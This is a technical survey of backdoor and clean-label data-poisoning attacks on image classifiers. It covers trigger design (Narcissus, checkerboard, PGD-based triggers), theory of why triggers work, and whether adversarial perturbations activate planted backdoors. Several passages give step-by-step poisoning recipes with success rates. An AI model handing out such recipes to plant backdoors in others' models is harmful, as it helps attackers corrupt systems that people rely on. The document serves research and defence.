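Clean-label poisoning with an arbitrary trigger barely works on its own. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tried it in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* by adding a small black-and-white pattern to the corner of CIFAR-10 pictures from the target class and leaving the labels alone. Even when they marked a quarter of the class's 5,000 training pictures, the attack's success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten target classes. A bird with a pattern in the corner still looks like a bird, so the model can label it correctly without using the pattern.

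Turner and colleagues therefore make the bird harder to recognise by perturbing the picture with untargeted PGD, using a surrogate model, before they add the corner pattern. The attack is ordinary except that it is meant to make the victim's model err during training. They limited the Euclidean length of the change to 300 on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 5 units per value if the change is spread evenly. All the pictures they inspected at this strength still matched their labels.

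The cat-and-dog classifier shows why this helps. Suppose the target class is "dog", and a dog picture with a lit corner scores +2. Its loss is about 0.13 and the slope with respect to the corner's weight v is −0.12, so a training step on this picture raises v only slightly. Perturbing the picture by about 25/255 against the signs of the weights lowers the score to −1. The loss is now 1.31 and the slope is −0.73, so the same training step raises v about six times as much.

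With 75 perturbed pictures, or 0.15% of the training set, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the target classes. Accuracy on clean pictures didn't visibly change, except when Turner and colleagues poisoned every training picture in the target class. The model then relied on the pattern so completely that it misclassified pictures from that class whenever the pattern was missing.

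The full-contrast pattern is easy to spot, so they also tested a fainter one that shifts the corner pixels by only 16 out of 255. They copied it into all four corners so that random cropping and flipping during training wouldn't remove it. This version needed about 300 poisoned images. Wherever the faint pattern worked more than 20% of the time, showing the trained model the full-contrast pattern instead raised the success rate to nearly 100%.

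The training loss is direct evidence that the model relies on the pattern. The loss on poisoned pictures was about as low as on clean ones, and often lower, but the loss on the same pictures without the pattern stayed high throughout training.

Making a picture hard to classify isn't enough, however. When Turner and colleagues added random noise instead of a PGD perturbation, a little noise helped the attack but a lot weakened it. They suggest that a model trained on pictures with no recognisable content learns to use the pattern only when there are no other features to use. At test time, the pattern has to outweigh the features of a clear picture of a frog. A PGD perturbation adds features of a wrong class, so the model learns to follow the pattern even when other features contradict it.

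These experiments assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and training procedure and can obtain similar data. A weaker attacker, who computed the perturbations on a different kind of network trained on a different dataset, was less successful but still did much better than with unperturbed pictures.

Other attacks use perturbations to keep the trigger out of the training set. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan et al., 2022) describes two of them. Hidden Trigger perturbs a target-class picture until a network's internal features for it resemble those of a picture from another class with the trigger added. Sleeper Agent matches gradients instead, so that training on the perturbed picture changes the weights much as training on a mislabelled picture with the trigger would. Both attacks redirect inputs from only one source class to the target class.

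### Using the perturbation as the trigger

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, use perturbations both to hide features and as a trigger. Their trigger is a universal adversarial patch, computed by lowering the loss for the target class. They call the patch the foundation of the method because it already contains information that fits the target class. They perturb videos from that class to disturb the original features, add the patch, and give the victim the correctly labeled videos. At test time they add only the patch. Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers*, also design triggers to help both plant and activate the backdoor, but generate a different one for each image.

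Narcissus drops the separate step of hiding features. Zeng and colleagues look for one pattern δ that makes pictures from the target class t look even more like that class to a surrogate model with weights θₛ. They minimise

Σ J(θₛ, x + δ, t), subject to no entry of δ exceeding ε in magnitude

where the sum runs over the attacker's pictures from the target class. The result resembles a targeted universal perturbation, but the attacker doesn't need training pictures from any other class. Zeng and colleagues describe δ as pointing towards the inside of the target class, a direction that depends less on where the boundaries with other classes lie.

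The attacker only needs examples of the target class and some public pictures of the same general kind. For an attack on CIFAR-10 with "bird" as the target, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train a surrogate on Tiny-ImageNet pictures, none of which belong to CIFAR-10's classes, and then briefly on birds.
2. Compute δ with 1,000 rounds of gradient descent, clipping each value to ±16/255.
3. Add δ to 25 of the 5,000 bird pictures in the victim's training set and leave their labels as "bird".
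4. At test time, multiply δ by three and add it to any picture.

Narcissus succeeded 97.36% of the time, compared with 3.21% for Turner and colleagues' attack using the same number of poisoned pictures. On a face dataset, Narcissus reached a 99.89% success rate with only three poisoned pictures. It also worked when the surrogate and the victim's model had different architectures, with success rates from 82% to 100% on CIFAR-10.

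The enlarged trigger that Narcissus uses at test time can shift pixel values by up to 48/255, far more than most perturbation attacks allow. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used patterns of only 10/255 to change most of the labels given by unmodified ImageNet networks, so the Narcissus trigger could plausibly fool some clean models too. Zeng and colleagues list a success rate of 0.44% for a clean model, but they give the same figure in a comparison involving different triggers, so it probably doesn't measure the effect of the enlarged Narcissus trigger.

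Later comparisons suggest that Narcissus depends heavily on enlarging the trigger at test time. In *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and kept every trigger within 16/255 in both training and testing. Narcissus succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 92% at its usual strength. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested it with 20 poisoned images and a budget of 10/255. It succeeded less than 1% of the time, even when they enlarged the trigger by half. They used a different target class and a smaller budget, so their result doesn't contradict the original one, but it shows how much the settings matter.

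Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, compute a separate perturbation for each picture and aim to make the model assign any picture to any class. They introduced the distinction between positive, neutral and negative triggers. A positive trigger, such as a targeted PGD perturbation, moves a clean model's output towards the target class. A neutral trigger, such as a BadNets corner patch, leaves the clean model's prediction unchanged, and a negative trigger moves the output away from the target.

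In one attack, the attacker first trains a clean classifier, called the trigger generator. For each training picture to be poisoned, the attacker chooses a label t and runs targeted PGD on the generator to lower the loss for t. The poisoned example is the perturbed picture with the label t. In the dirty-label version, t is a random wrong label. In the clean-label version, t is the correct label, so perturbing a picture of a cat increases the probability the generator assigns to "cat". After the victim trains on the data, the attacker perturbs test pictures towards any chosen class in the same way.

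Huang and colleagues used a budget of 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 13/255, and averaged the success rate over all target classes. They compared their attack with a version of BadNets that has a different patch for each class:

| Dataset | Classes | Dirty-label, 1% poisoned: PGD trigger | Dirty-label, 1% poisoned: patches | Clean-label, 10% poisoned: PGD trigger | Clean-label, 10% poisoned: patches |
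|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 93.13% | 99.32% | 86.83% | 46.28% |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 43 | 85.48% | 23.6% | 39.83% | 0.03% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 22.23% | 0.23% | 24.01% | 0.83% |

On CIFAR-10, the PGD triggers had a success rate of 98.53% with false labels and 92.22% with correct ones. Poisoning doesn't account for all of this success, because a clean model already misclassifies many inputs with the same perturbations.

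The table shows that PGD triggers are most useful when the attacker has many target classes or can't change the labels. With false labels and a single target on CIFAR-10, a PGD trigger succeeded 99.91% of the time, an ordinary BadNets patch 99.87%, and negative triggers only 0.01%.

This attacker needs more information than Narcissus does, namely the clean training set and the victim's architecture. Knowing the architecture mattered little in the dirty-label CIFAR-10 tests. The success rate stayed between 87% and 99% even when the generator and the victim's model had different architectures.

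### Why are these triggers easy to learn?

A perturbation that already raises the target class's score makes training easier, because the classifier doesn't have to learn an entirely new association. This explanation holds only if perturbations contain something a network can learn from, which Ilyas and colleagues (2019) tested in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They perturbed training pictures towards other classes and labelled each one with the class it was pushed towards, so a picture that a person would call a dog might be labelled "cat".

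Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these pictures alone. It classified ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures far better than chance. Its training pictures had looked mislabelled to people, so it must have learned patterns from the perturbations that also apply to real pictures. Huang and colleagues write that the perturbations reflect patterns in the data that are highly predictive but incomprehensible to humans. Their dirty-label attack applies nearly the same method to 1% of a training set.

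The cat-and-dog classifier learned its weights from the differences between real dogs and real cats. The FGSM pattern copies the signs of those weights, so it is a faint summary of those differences.

Zeng and colleagues tried to remove the Narcissus backdoor with I-BAU, a defence that alternates between reconstructing a possible trigger and training the model to ignore it. While the trigger still worked, the reconstructed patterns began to show recognisable features of the training images. Accuracy on clean images fell as the model unlearned those features. The researchers concluded that the trigger was as hard to remove as the natural features of the class.

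This explanation doesn't fully account for the clean-label attacks, though. Turner and colleagues made target-class pictures harder to classify so that the model would have to rely on the trigger, whereas Narcissus makes them easier. In the linear classifier, adding the "dog" pattern at 16/255 to a picture of a dog that scores +2 raises its score to about 3.9 and lowers its loss from 0.13 to 0.02, so the classifier would learn less from it than from an unaltered picture. A deep network trained from scratch might learn the pattern before it learns to recognise the varied animals, because the pattern is identical in every poisoned picture, but this is a guess.

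### A theorem about clean-label triggers

Yu and colleagues prove that a clean-label trigger will work if it meets certain conditions. They compare F, a network trained on the poisoned data, with G, a network trained on clean data. P(x) is the trigger for picture x and may differ from one picture to the next. If F fits the poisoned training set well and the set is large enough, F will give the target label to most pictures with the trigger, provided that the trigger is:

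- **Adversarial.** When the attacker adds the trigger to pictures from the target class, G gives their correct label a low probability. The trigger pushes these pictures away from their own class, as Turner and colleagues' perturbations do. Narcissus pushes them further in.
- **Similar across inputs.** Triggers for pictures of other classes resemble those for pictures of the target class. A single fixed pattern meets this condition exactly.
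- **A shortcut.** Poisoning changes the network's output for the target class by about the same amount whether the network sees the trigger alone or on a picture. Under some further assumptions, this holds if a linear classifier can separate the poisoned pictures from the clean ones.

The proof goes roughly as follows. F has learned to give the target label to poisoned pictures from the target class. G would misclassify those pictures because the trigger is adversarial, so F's answer must come from something it learned from the poison. F also responds to the trigger alone, because the trigger is a shortcut. Triggers for other classes look similar, so F responds to those too. The shortcut condition then implies that F still responds when the attacker adds these triggers to pictures from the other classes.

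The bound on the failure rate includes F's average loss on the poisoned data divided by the share of the target class that the attacker poisoned, so poisoning fewer pictures weakens the guarantee. A separate theorem bounds F's error on clean pictures and places no conditions on the trigger.

Yu and colleagues built an attack to fit these conditions. It runs PGD on one network to push each picture away from its correct class, changing every part of the picture except the upper left corner. They fill that corner with shortcut noise. To compute the noise, they train a second network to tell altered pictures from clean ones and choose the noise that makes this easiest. The attacker needs a clean dataset to train both networks. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded 90% to 93% of the time on three architectures.

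They also tested the ingredients separately. Their success rates appear to include pictures that already belong to the target class, which sets a floor of about 10%:

| Trigger, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned | Success at 16/255 | Success at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, the same on every picture | 12% | 99% |
| Universal perturbation | 51% | 92% |
| PGD perturbation, different for each picture | 22% | 80% |
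| Shortcut noise | 30% | 93% |
| PGD perturbation with shortcut noise in the corner | 93% | 99% |

At 16/255, the combined trigger does far better than either of its parts, which supports the theorem. But an attacker with a larger budget doesn't need such a careful design. At 32/255, a fixed pattern of random noise did as well as the combined trigger, and making it requires no gradients. The PGD perturbations reached 80% even though they differ from image to image, so a trigger can work without fully meeting the similarity condition. The theorem's conditions are sufficient for an attack to succeed but may not be necessary.

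### Triggers that need no gradients

In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) find the best trigger from how the data vary, without using the features of any class. They analyse linear classifiers on two classes of data, each with a bell-shaped distribution around its own mean. The attacker takes some training examples from one class, adds a trigger of strength s in a direction v, and flips their labels. The trigger's strength at test time is fixed, as the size of a sticker on a road sign might be.

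For the squared loss, they show that the classifier's weight in the trigger's direction is approximately

h(s) = A·s / (B + C·s²)

where A, B and C are positive and don't depend on s. This weight grows with s at first, peaks at s = √(B/C), and then shrinks. A very strong training trigger makes the poisoned examples easy to fit with a small weight, and a small weight barely responds to the weaker trigger at test time. In the cat-and-dog classifier, a corner pixel ten times as bright in training would need a weight of only 0.3 instead of 3 to have the same effect. An ordinary lit corner would then add just 0.3 to a cat's score.

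The attack is most effective in the direction where the clean data vary least. If clean pictures vary a lot in a direction, a large weight there disturbs their scores, so training keeps that weight small. The corner pixel in BadNets is an extreme case, because it doesn't vary at all in clean pictures. Flynn and colleagues also tested a deep network, a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the data poisoned, and found that the attack again worked best at a moderate training strength and in low-variance directions.

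Flynn and colleagues' proof doesn't compare low-variance patterns with positive triggers, which resemble a class's own features, so it doesn't contradict the success of those triggers. They assume that the trigger's direction is nearly unrelated to the difference between the class means, since the usual patches aren't designed to match a class. Their proof also covers only false labels, while Yu and colleagues' theorem covers correct ones.

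The Checkerboard attack applies the low-variance idea to clean-label poisoning. Yang and colleagues look for a pattern δ, with entries between −1 and 1, that maximises δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of natural images. This quantity is large when the pattern is strong in directions where pictures vary little. Their attacker doesn't know Σ, so they replace it with a simple assumption that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. The problem then becomes to choose a brightness change gᵢ for each pixel i that maximises

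λ · Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β · Σ gᵢ²

where the first sum runs over all pairs of horizontal and vertical neighbours, the second runs over all pixels, and λ and β are positive constants. No pair can contribute more than 4 to the first sum, and no pixel can contribute more than 1 to the second. A checkerboard of alternating +1 and −1 reaches both limits everywhere, so no other pattern can beat it. The attacker can draw this trigger without a model, a gradient or any training data, and then needs only some target-class pictures to put it on.

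Yang and colleagues poisoned 20 CIFAR-10 pictures with a checkerboard of strength 10/255 and reached a success rate of 95.72% at the same strength. With a single poisoned picture, the rate was 74.41%. The pattern succeeded at most 5.20% of the time on clean models, so nearly all of its success comes from the poisoning. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, the attack needed more poisoned pictures and a stronger pattern, reaching 83.76% with 520 pictures (40% of the target class) and a strength of 16/255. It also did worse on transformers, a different type of network. A small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned pictures gave the target label only 35.77% of the time.

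Their comparison of patterns suggests that low variance is only part of the explanation. When they used the covariance measured from CIFAR-10 instead of the neighbour assumption, the resulting colour pattern succeeded 10.23% of the time. Restricting the pattern to brightness, by making the same change in all three colours, raised this to 93.48%. If low variance were the whole explanation, the unrestricted pattern should have done at least as well, although errors in estimating such a large covariance matrix may have hurt it. Vertical stripes reached 84.01% and horizontal ones 58.44%, even though the two are equally good under the theory.

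Because the checkerboard pattern is so fine, moderate blurring of the test pictures cut the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to nearly zero. Yang and colleagues partly restored it, to between 51% and 71%, by using squares two pixels wide and poisoning 100 pictures instead of 20.

### Changing the input and the model together

An attacker who controls the model can adjust it and the input together. In *A Tale of Evil Twins*, Pang, Shen and colleagues (2020) treat perturbation and model poisoning as parts of a single optimisation problem. The attacker chooses an altered input x′ and altered weights θ′ to minimise

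J(θ′, x′, t), with x′ close to x and θ′ close to θ

Here t is the target label, and keeping θ′ close to θ means preserving the model's behaviour on other inputs. Changing only the input gives an ordinary targeted perturbation, while changing only the weights gives a model that misclassifies a particular unaltered input. Pang and colleagues report that using either kind of change makes the other much more effective. They also used this effect to make backdoors harder to detect.

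In the cat-and-dog classifier, for example, a perturbation of 4/255 raises the cat's score from −0.5 to about −0.02, which isn't quite enough to change its label. If the attacker makes every weight in w a fifth larger and adjusts b so that the unaltered cat still scores −0.5, the same perturbation raises the score by a fifth more than before, to about +0.08, and the classifier labels the cat a dog. The larger weights help the attacker only because they multiply the perturbation.

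AdvTrojan, an attack by Liu, Khalil and colleagues (2021), requires both a planted trigger and a perturbation at test time. Suppose poisoning has given the corner pixel a weight of only 0.3. Lighting the corner alone raises the cat image's score to −0.2, and a perturbation of 2/255 alone raises it to about −0.26. The classifier still labels the image "cat" in either case. Together they raise the score to about +0.04, and the label changes to "dog". Testing the trigger and the perturbation separately would miss this attack.

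Adversarial examples in training data don't always plant a backdoor. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl and colleagues (2021) use them to make the victim's classifier less accurate overall. The attack uses no trigger, and the attacker doesn't need to alter anything at test time.

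## What does a gradient-based attack do to a model that already has a backdoor?

Running PGD on a backdoored model could activate the backdoor even if the person running it doesn't know the backdoor exists, because the planted response is one more weakness that PGD can exploit, alongside those of any clean model. If this happened often, adversarial examples would reveal which class a backdoor targets. It would also be harder to tell whether the backdoor or an ordinary weakness had caused a particular error.

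### The pull towards the target class

*Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Mu, Niu and colleagues, 2022) reports that an untargeted attack on a backdoored model very often makes the model choose the backdoor's target class. The researchers trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with 10% of the data poisoned, then ran untargeted attacks on 10,000 images. On a clean model, the wrong labels were spread about evenly across the other classes. On a model with a WaNet backdoor, at least 40% of the adversarial examples were classified as the target class.

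Mu and colleagues repeated this with each of the ten classes as the target, and the most common wrong label changed to match, so the effect can't come from one class attracting adversarial examples on every model. They saw the same effect with blended triggers, with SIG (a clean-label backdoor whose trigger is a pattern of stripes), and with backdoors that have a different target for each true class. In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) extended the work to PGD and to an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and found the effect with both.

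Both papers also compare the pictures' features, the output of the last convolutional layer, just before the layer that computes the class scores. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, Niu and colleagues found a distance of 0.90 between the features of the backdoored model's adversarial examples and those of pictures with the trigger. The distance to the clean model's adversarial examples was 2.64. The other four backdoors they tested gave the same ordering, although the gap for BadNets on road signs was small (0.87 against 1.18).

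This similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the next layer computes class scores directly from these features. Two pictures that get the same label will usually have similar features, whatever led the model to that label.

Mu and colleagues suggest that poisoning creates "backdoor neurons", units inside the network that respond to the trigger. An attack that follows the gradient would then tend to activate these units because doing so is an easy way to raise the loss. They offer this as speculation, but they also prove a related result for linear classifiers. Suppose the poisoner adds a pattern P to ℓ training pictures, and let r be the perturbation and r_P its component along P. Under their assumptions,

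|r_P| / |r| ≥ cA / √(c²A² + (A + B)²)

where c = √2 − 1, A = ℓ|P|² and B = √2·K / (e^τ + K). K is the number of classes, and τ is the margin by which the classifier separates the clean pictures. The bound rises with more poisoned pictures, a stronger trigger or a wider margin, but it never exceeds 0.38, however large A becomes. It guarantees that the perturbation has a substantial component along the trigger. It doesn't support the stronger conclusion in both papers that the perturbation is very similar to the trigger, because most of it could still point elsewhere.

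### New triggers from adversarial examples

If adversarial examples contain traces of the trigger, someone who doesn't know the trigger might be able to extract a working one from them. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) did this for patch triggers in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, with access to the poisoned classifier and some test images but not the original trigger or the training data.

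The main obstacle is that adversarial examples for ordinary networks look like noise to people, so Sun and colleagues first make the classifier more robust without retraining it. They add random noise to many copies of the picture, pass each copy through a separate denoising network and then the classifier, and take the most common answer. Adversarial examples for this smoothed classifier contain shapes and colours that people can recognise.

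In one demonstration, a classifier trained to tell pandas from aeroplanes has a backdoor that makes it label pandas with a small patch as aeroplanes. When Sun and colleagues perturbed panda pictures to attack a smoothed version of this classifier, blotches appeared in colours related to those of the patch. Far fewer appeared when they used a clean classifier. A person can then make a new trigger by cropping out a blotch or filling a square with its colour.

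The new triggers worked on pictures that were not used to make them, and Sun and colleagues report that the new triggers matched or beat the original. The same procedure did not break clean classifiers. This control matters because a universal perturbation can fool a clean model too.

When the original trigger was a patch of random noise, the blotches no longer matched its colours. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their own experience in choosing blotches may have influenced the results, so they ran a study with other users. The panda demonstration can't test whether untargeted attacks prefer the target class, because a two-class model has only one possible wrong class for each image.

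### Conflicting results

In 2026, Abad and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment as Mu and colleagues and found the opposite. They attacked backdoored ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 using 20 steps of untargeted PGD with a budget of 8/255. For all four backdoors they tried, the target class was among the least common wrong answers. With WaNet, only 1.03% of images were classified as the target class, whereas an even spread over the nine wrong classes would give about 11%.

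When Abad and colleagues switched to targeted PGD, the same budget moved 98.18% of pictures into the backdoor's target class with BadNets, 96.99% with a blended trigger and 99.07% with WaNet, but only 22.34% with Input-Aware. They conclude that untargeted PGD crosses the nearest class boundary, which for most pictures isn't the target class's. A defender therefore can't treat a lack of adversarial examples in a class as evidence that the class has no backdoor.

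Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) found an intermediate result in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and processes them through layers that exchange information between patches. The researchers downloaded backdoored transformers from a public collection and ran five steps of untargeted PGD with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the share of 3,200 pictures that reached the target class when the poisoning rate was 10%. If the pictures were spread evenly across the incorrect classes, the share would be about 11% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet.

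| Backdoor | Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | 19.6% | 7.6% | – |
| TrojanNN | Patch computed from a trained model | 17.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| Blended | Fixed image over the whole picture | 19.5% | 0.2% | – |
| Input-Aware | Different for each picture | – | 0% | – |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 37.6% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| SSBA | Faint pattern, different for each picture | 15.9% | 0.1% | 69.5% |
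| BPP | Fewer colour levels | 20.5% | 41.5% | – |

The strongest effects all involve faint triggers, but not every faint trigger has a strong effect on every dataset. The results also vary a lot between models. When 5% of the data is poisoned instead of 10%, the share for SSBA on Tiny ImageNet falls from 69.5% to 3.8%, while the share for BPP on CIFAR-10 rises from 20.5% to 59.3%. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so some of this variation may be chance.

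Some of the CIFAR-10 effect may not be caused by the backdoors. For TrojanNN, blended triggers and SSBA, the share of adversarial examples classified as the target class stays between 15% and 21% whether the attacker poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. The target is always the same class, and the figures would be much the same if any model, backdoored or not, put slightly more adversarial examples in that class than in the average class. Measuring the share on a clean transformer would show whether this is the case.

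### What could explain the conflict?

Architecture can't explain why Mu and colleagues disagree with Abad and colleagues, since both used versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The number of classes doesn't explain it either, because Mu and colleagues also saw the pull on road signs, with 43 classes. The number of classes may still help explain the weak effects on CIFAR-100.

How well the model learned the backdoor probably affects how many adversarial examples land in the backdoor's target class. Mu and colleagues' WaNet trigger worked 99.50% of the time on CIFAR-10, on a model with 94.15% clean accuracy. Abad and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks for at most 20 epochs, and their WaNet trigger worked only 60.29% of the time, with clean accuracy of about 79%. In the transformers, the share of adversarial examples that landed in WaNet's target class on CIFAR-10 was 11.4% with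 1% of the data poisoned and 34.7% with 5%, which also suggests that the share rises when the model learns the backdoor better. But Abad and colleagues' BadNets trigger worked 97.30% of the time, and untargeted PGD still avoided its target class.

The type of budget is another likely cause. Niu and colleagues mainly limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation, while the two 2026 papers limited the change to each pixel value. The cat-and-dog classifier shows why this could matter, because its poisoned corner has a weight of 3 and every other value only ±0.01.

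If PGD can change each value by at most 8/255, brightening the corner adds only 0.09 to the score. Changes to the other values add 0.96 in total, so the backdoor accounts for about 9% of the shift. If the limit is instead on the perturbation's Euclidean length, the best perturbation changes each value in proportion to its weight. To make the model classify the cat that scores −0.5 as a dog, this perturbation brightens the corner by about 41/255 and changes every other value by about 0.14/255, so the backdoor accounts for 97% of the shift.

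Either budget allows an attack to add a faint trigger spread over the whole picture. Suppose the attacker had planted a pattern that changes every value by 4/255 and adds the same 3 points to the score. PGD with 8/255 per value could apply this pattern at double strength and add 6 points, far more than the ordinary weights contribute. This would explain why WaNet, SSBA and BPP produced the strongest effects in the transformers. Karayalçin and colleagues give a similar explanation.

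The budget can't be the whole explanation, because Niu and colleagues say they also saw the effect when they limited each value separately. Mu and colleagues used different perturbation settings for each backdoor, which may have favoured settings that made the pull stronger. Abad and colleagues used only one target class and didn't show where a clean model's adversarial examples land, so examples might rarely land in that class even without a backdoor. A fair comparison would test both kinds of budget on the same models, and include a clean model and several target classes.

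### The backdoor direction

A model might classify a perturbed picture of a cat as "aeroplane" because the perturbation activated the backdoor, or because it added features that the model associates with real aeroplanes. Counting labels can't distinguish these two cases, so researchers look at activations, the numbers that a layer of the network produces for a given picture.

Abad and colleagues take pictures that the model classifies correctly and record a layer's activations with and without the trigger. If μ_clean and μ_trig are the two averages, the backdoor direction is

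d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

The division scales d to length 1, so d keeps only the direction of the average shift. Computing d this way requires knowing the trigger, so the method is useful for research but not practical for finding hidden backdoors.

Karayalçin and colleagues use the same average shift without the division, and they tested whether it actually controls the backdoor. For 33 transformers whose triggers worked at least 90% of the time, they chose the most representative layer for each model. Adding the shift to the activations of clean pictures made the models give the target label 93.7% of the time on average. They also changed the weights so that the network could no longer write anything along the direction. If r̂ is the direction and W a weight matrix, the new matrix is

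W_new = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

Removing the direction cut the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7% and lowered clean accuracy only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Blended triggers on CIFAR-100 were the main exception. With 5% of the data poisoned, they still succeeded 53.9% of the time.

To compare a perturbation with the backdoor direction, Karayalçin and colleagues subtract a picture's activations before PGD from those after it, then compute the cosine similarity between this change and the direction. A value of 1 means that the two point the same way, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposite. The table shows averages for models with 10% of the data poisoned. "Target" means adversarial examples that reached the target class, and "other" means the rest.

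| Model | Layer 7: target | Layer 7: other | Layer 11: target | Layer 11: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPP, CIFAR-100 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| WaNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.72 | −0.18 | 0.73 | −0.06 |
| SSBA, Tiny ImageNet | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| BadNets, CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.29 | −0.02 |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | −0.17 | 0.23 | −0.08 |

In the first three models, the perturbations that reached the target class had already shifted the activations along the backdoor direction by the middle of the network. This is the best evidence that untargeted PGD can activate a backdoor without knowledge of the trigger. In the BadNets model, these perturbations differ from the others only near the output. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute this late difference mostly to the label itself, since any picture the model assigns to the target class must have final activations that favour that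 class.

The WaNet results on CIFAR-10 are harder to interpret. More than a third of the adversarial examples were classified as the target class, but their average similarity at layer 7 was only 0.21. The standard deviation was 0.49, so some perturbations probably activated the backdoor while others changed the prediction in a different way. A high share of examples in the target class is therefore not enough to show that the backdoor is responsible.

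### Do alternative triggers use the backdoor?

Abad and colleagues argue that a backdoor responds to many patterns besides the planted trigger. They compare a backdoored model to a hash function, which maps many inputs to the same output. A network compresses each picture into far fewer numbers, so many different changes to a picture can shift its features in the same direction. They found that the final layer converts a shift along d into a much higher score for the target class, so anything that produces this shift should have the same effect as the trigger.

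To find such patterns, they added a term to targeted PGD. Their guided attack maximises

−J(θ, x′, t) + β · ⟨φ(x′), d⟩

where φ(x′) is the picture's feature vector and β sets the weight of the second term. The first term rewards the target label, and the second rewards features that lie further along the backdoor direction. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 32/255, the attack reached the target class from 92% to 100% of pictures, depending on the backdoor and the network.

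These success rates don't show that the attack used the backdoor, because targeted PGD also works on clean models, and 32/255 is a large perturbation budget. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that a targeted perturbation may take a shortcut unrelated to the backdoor. But they report only the planted trigger as a baseline for clean models, and neither their main results nor their appendices include targeted PGD on a clean model.

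The missing baseline also makes the Input-Aware result hard to interpret. Targeted PGD at 8/255 succeeded on 22% of pictures for the Input-Aware model and on at least 97% for the models with the other three backdoors. If the rate for a clean model were also near 97%, the three high rates would not be evidence that backdoors have any effect, and the Input-Aware model would be unusually resistant. If it were near 22%, the other three backdoors would have made their models much easier to attack.

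Alignment with d doesn't answer the question either. The guided attack aligned better than targeted PGD in every setting, and the gap grew with β, but the attack's formula rewards alignment, so this only shows that the optimisation worked. Abad and colleagues also measure d just before the final layer, where a shift towards the target class is hard to distinguish from a shift along the backdoor direction. The middle layers of the transformers gave a more informative comparison.

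At 32/255 on ResNet-18, guiding the attack along the backdoor direction did not improve on targeted PGD for any of the four backdoors on any of the three datasets, and it did slightly worse in all but one case. On Tiny ImageNet with BadNets, for example, the guided attack succeeded 89.48% of the time, compared with 93.20% for targeted PGD. If the backdoor direction were an especially easy route to the target label, the guidance should have helped. But the extra term that guides the attack may interfere with reaching that label, so these results don't rule out that both attacks use the backdoor.

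Abad and colleagues also argue that two repair methods left the backdoor in place. The repairs cut the original trigger's success rate to 21% or less, but the guided attack still succeeded on 63% to 87% of pictures. An ordinary perturbation would also work on a model whose backdoor had been completely removed, so this result should be compared with the same clean-model baseline.

Sun and colleagues have better evidence for alternative triggers, at least when the original trigger is a patch. Their new triggers are fixed patterns that work on many pictures, and their method failed on clean classifiers. Abad and colleagues compute a separate perturbation for each picture and model. They say the strongest evidence for their view would be a single alternative trigger that works across many inputs and models, but they leave the search for one to future work.

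### Attacks that start from a triggered picture

An attacker can also run untargeted PGD on a picture that already carries the trigger, to push it away from the target label. In *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with six backdoors in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned, and counted the steps PGD needed to change each picture's label. Triggered pictures generally took more steps than clean ones for all six backdoors, and the difference was larger for WaNet, TrojanNN and Input-Aware than for BadNets and blended triggers.

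In the cat-and-dog classifier, the clean cat scores −0.5 and the triggered cat, with its lit corner, scores +2.5. Each PGD step of 1/255 moves the score by about 0.13, so the clean cat is labelled a dog after four steps, while the triggered cat needs 19 steps to be labelled a cat again. With a budget of 8/255, PGD could not change the triggered cat's label. Yin and colleagues similarly explain that the trigger ties the picture strongly to the target label, so changing the label takes a larger perturbation. However, the distributions for clean and triggered pictures overlap, so a fixed cut-off wouldn't separate them reliably.

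Yin and colleagues found that when PGD did change the label of a triggered picture, it restored the correct one at least 40% of the time with every backdoor. They suggest that the perturbation bypasses the backdoor neurons, so the model classifies the picture by its content. Put more simply, the trigger raises the target class's score but leaves the rest of the picture intact, so the true class is often the runner-up. Pushing the picture out of the target class then tends to move it into the true one.

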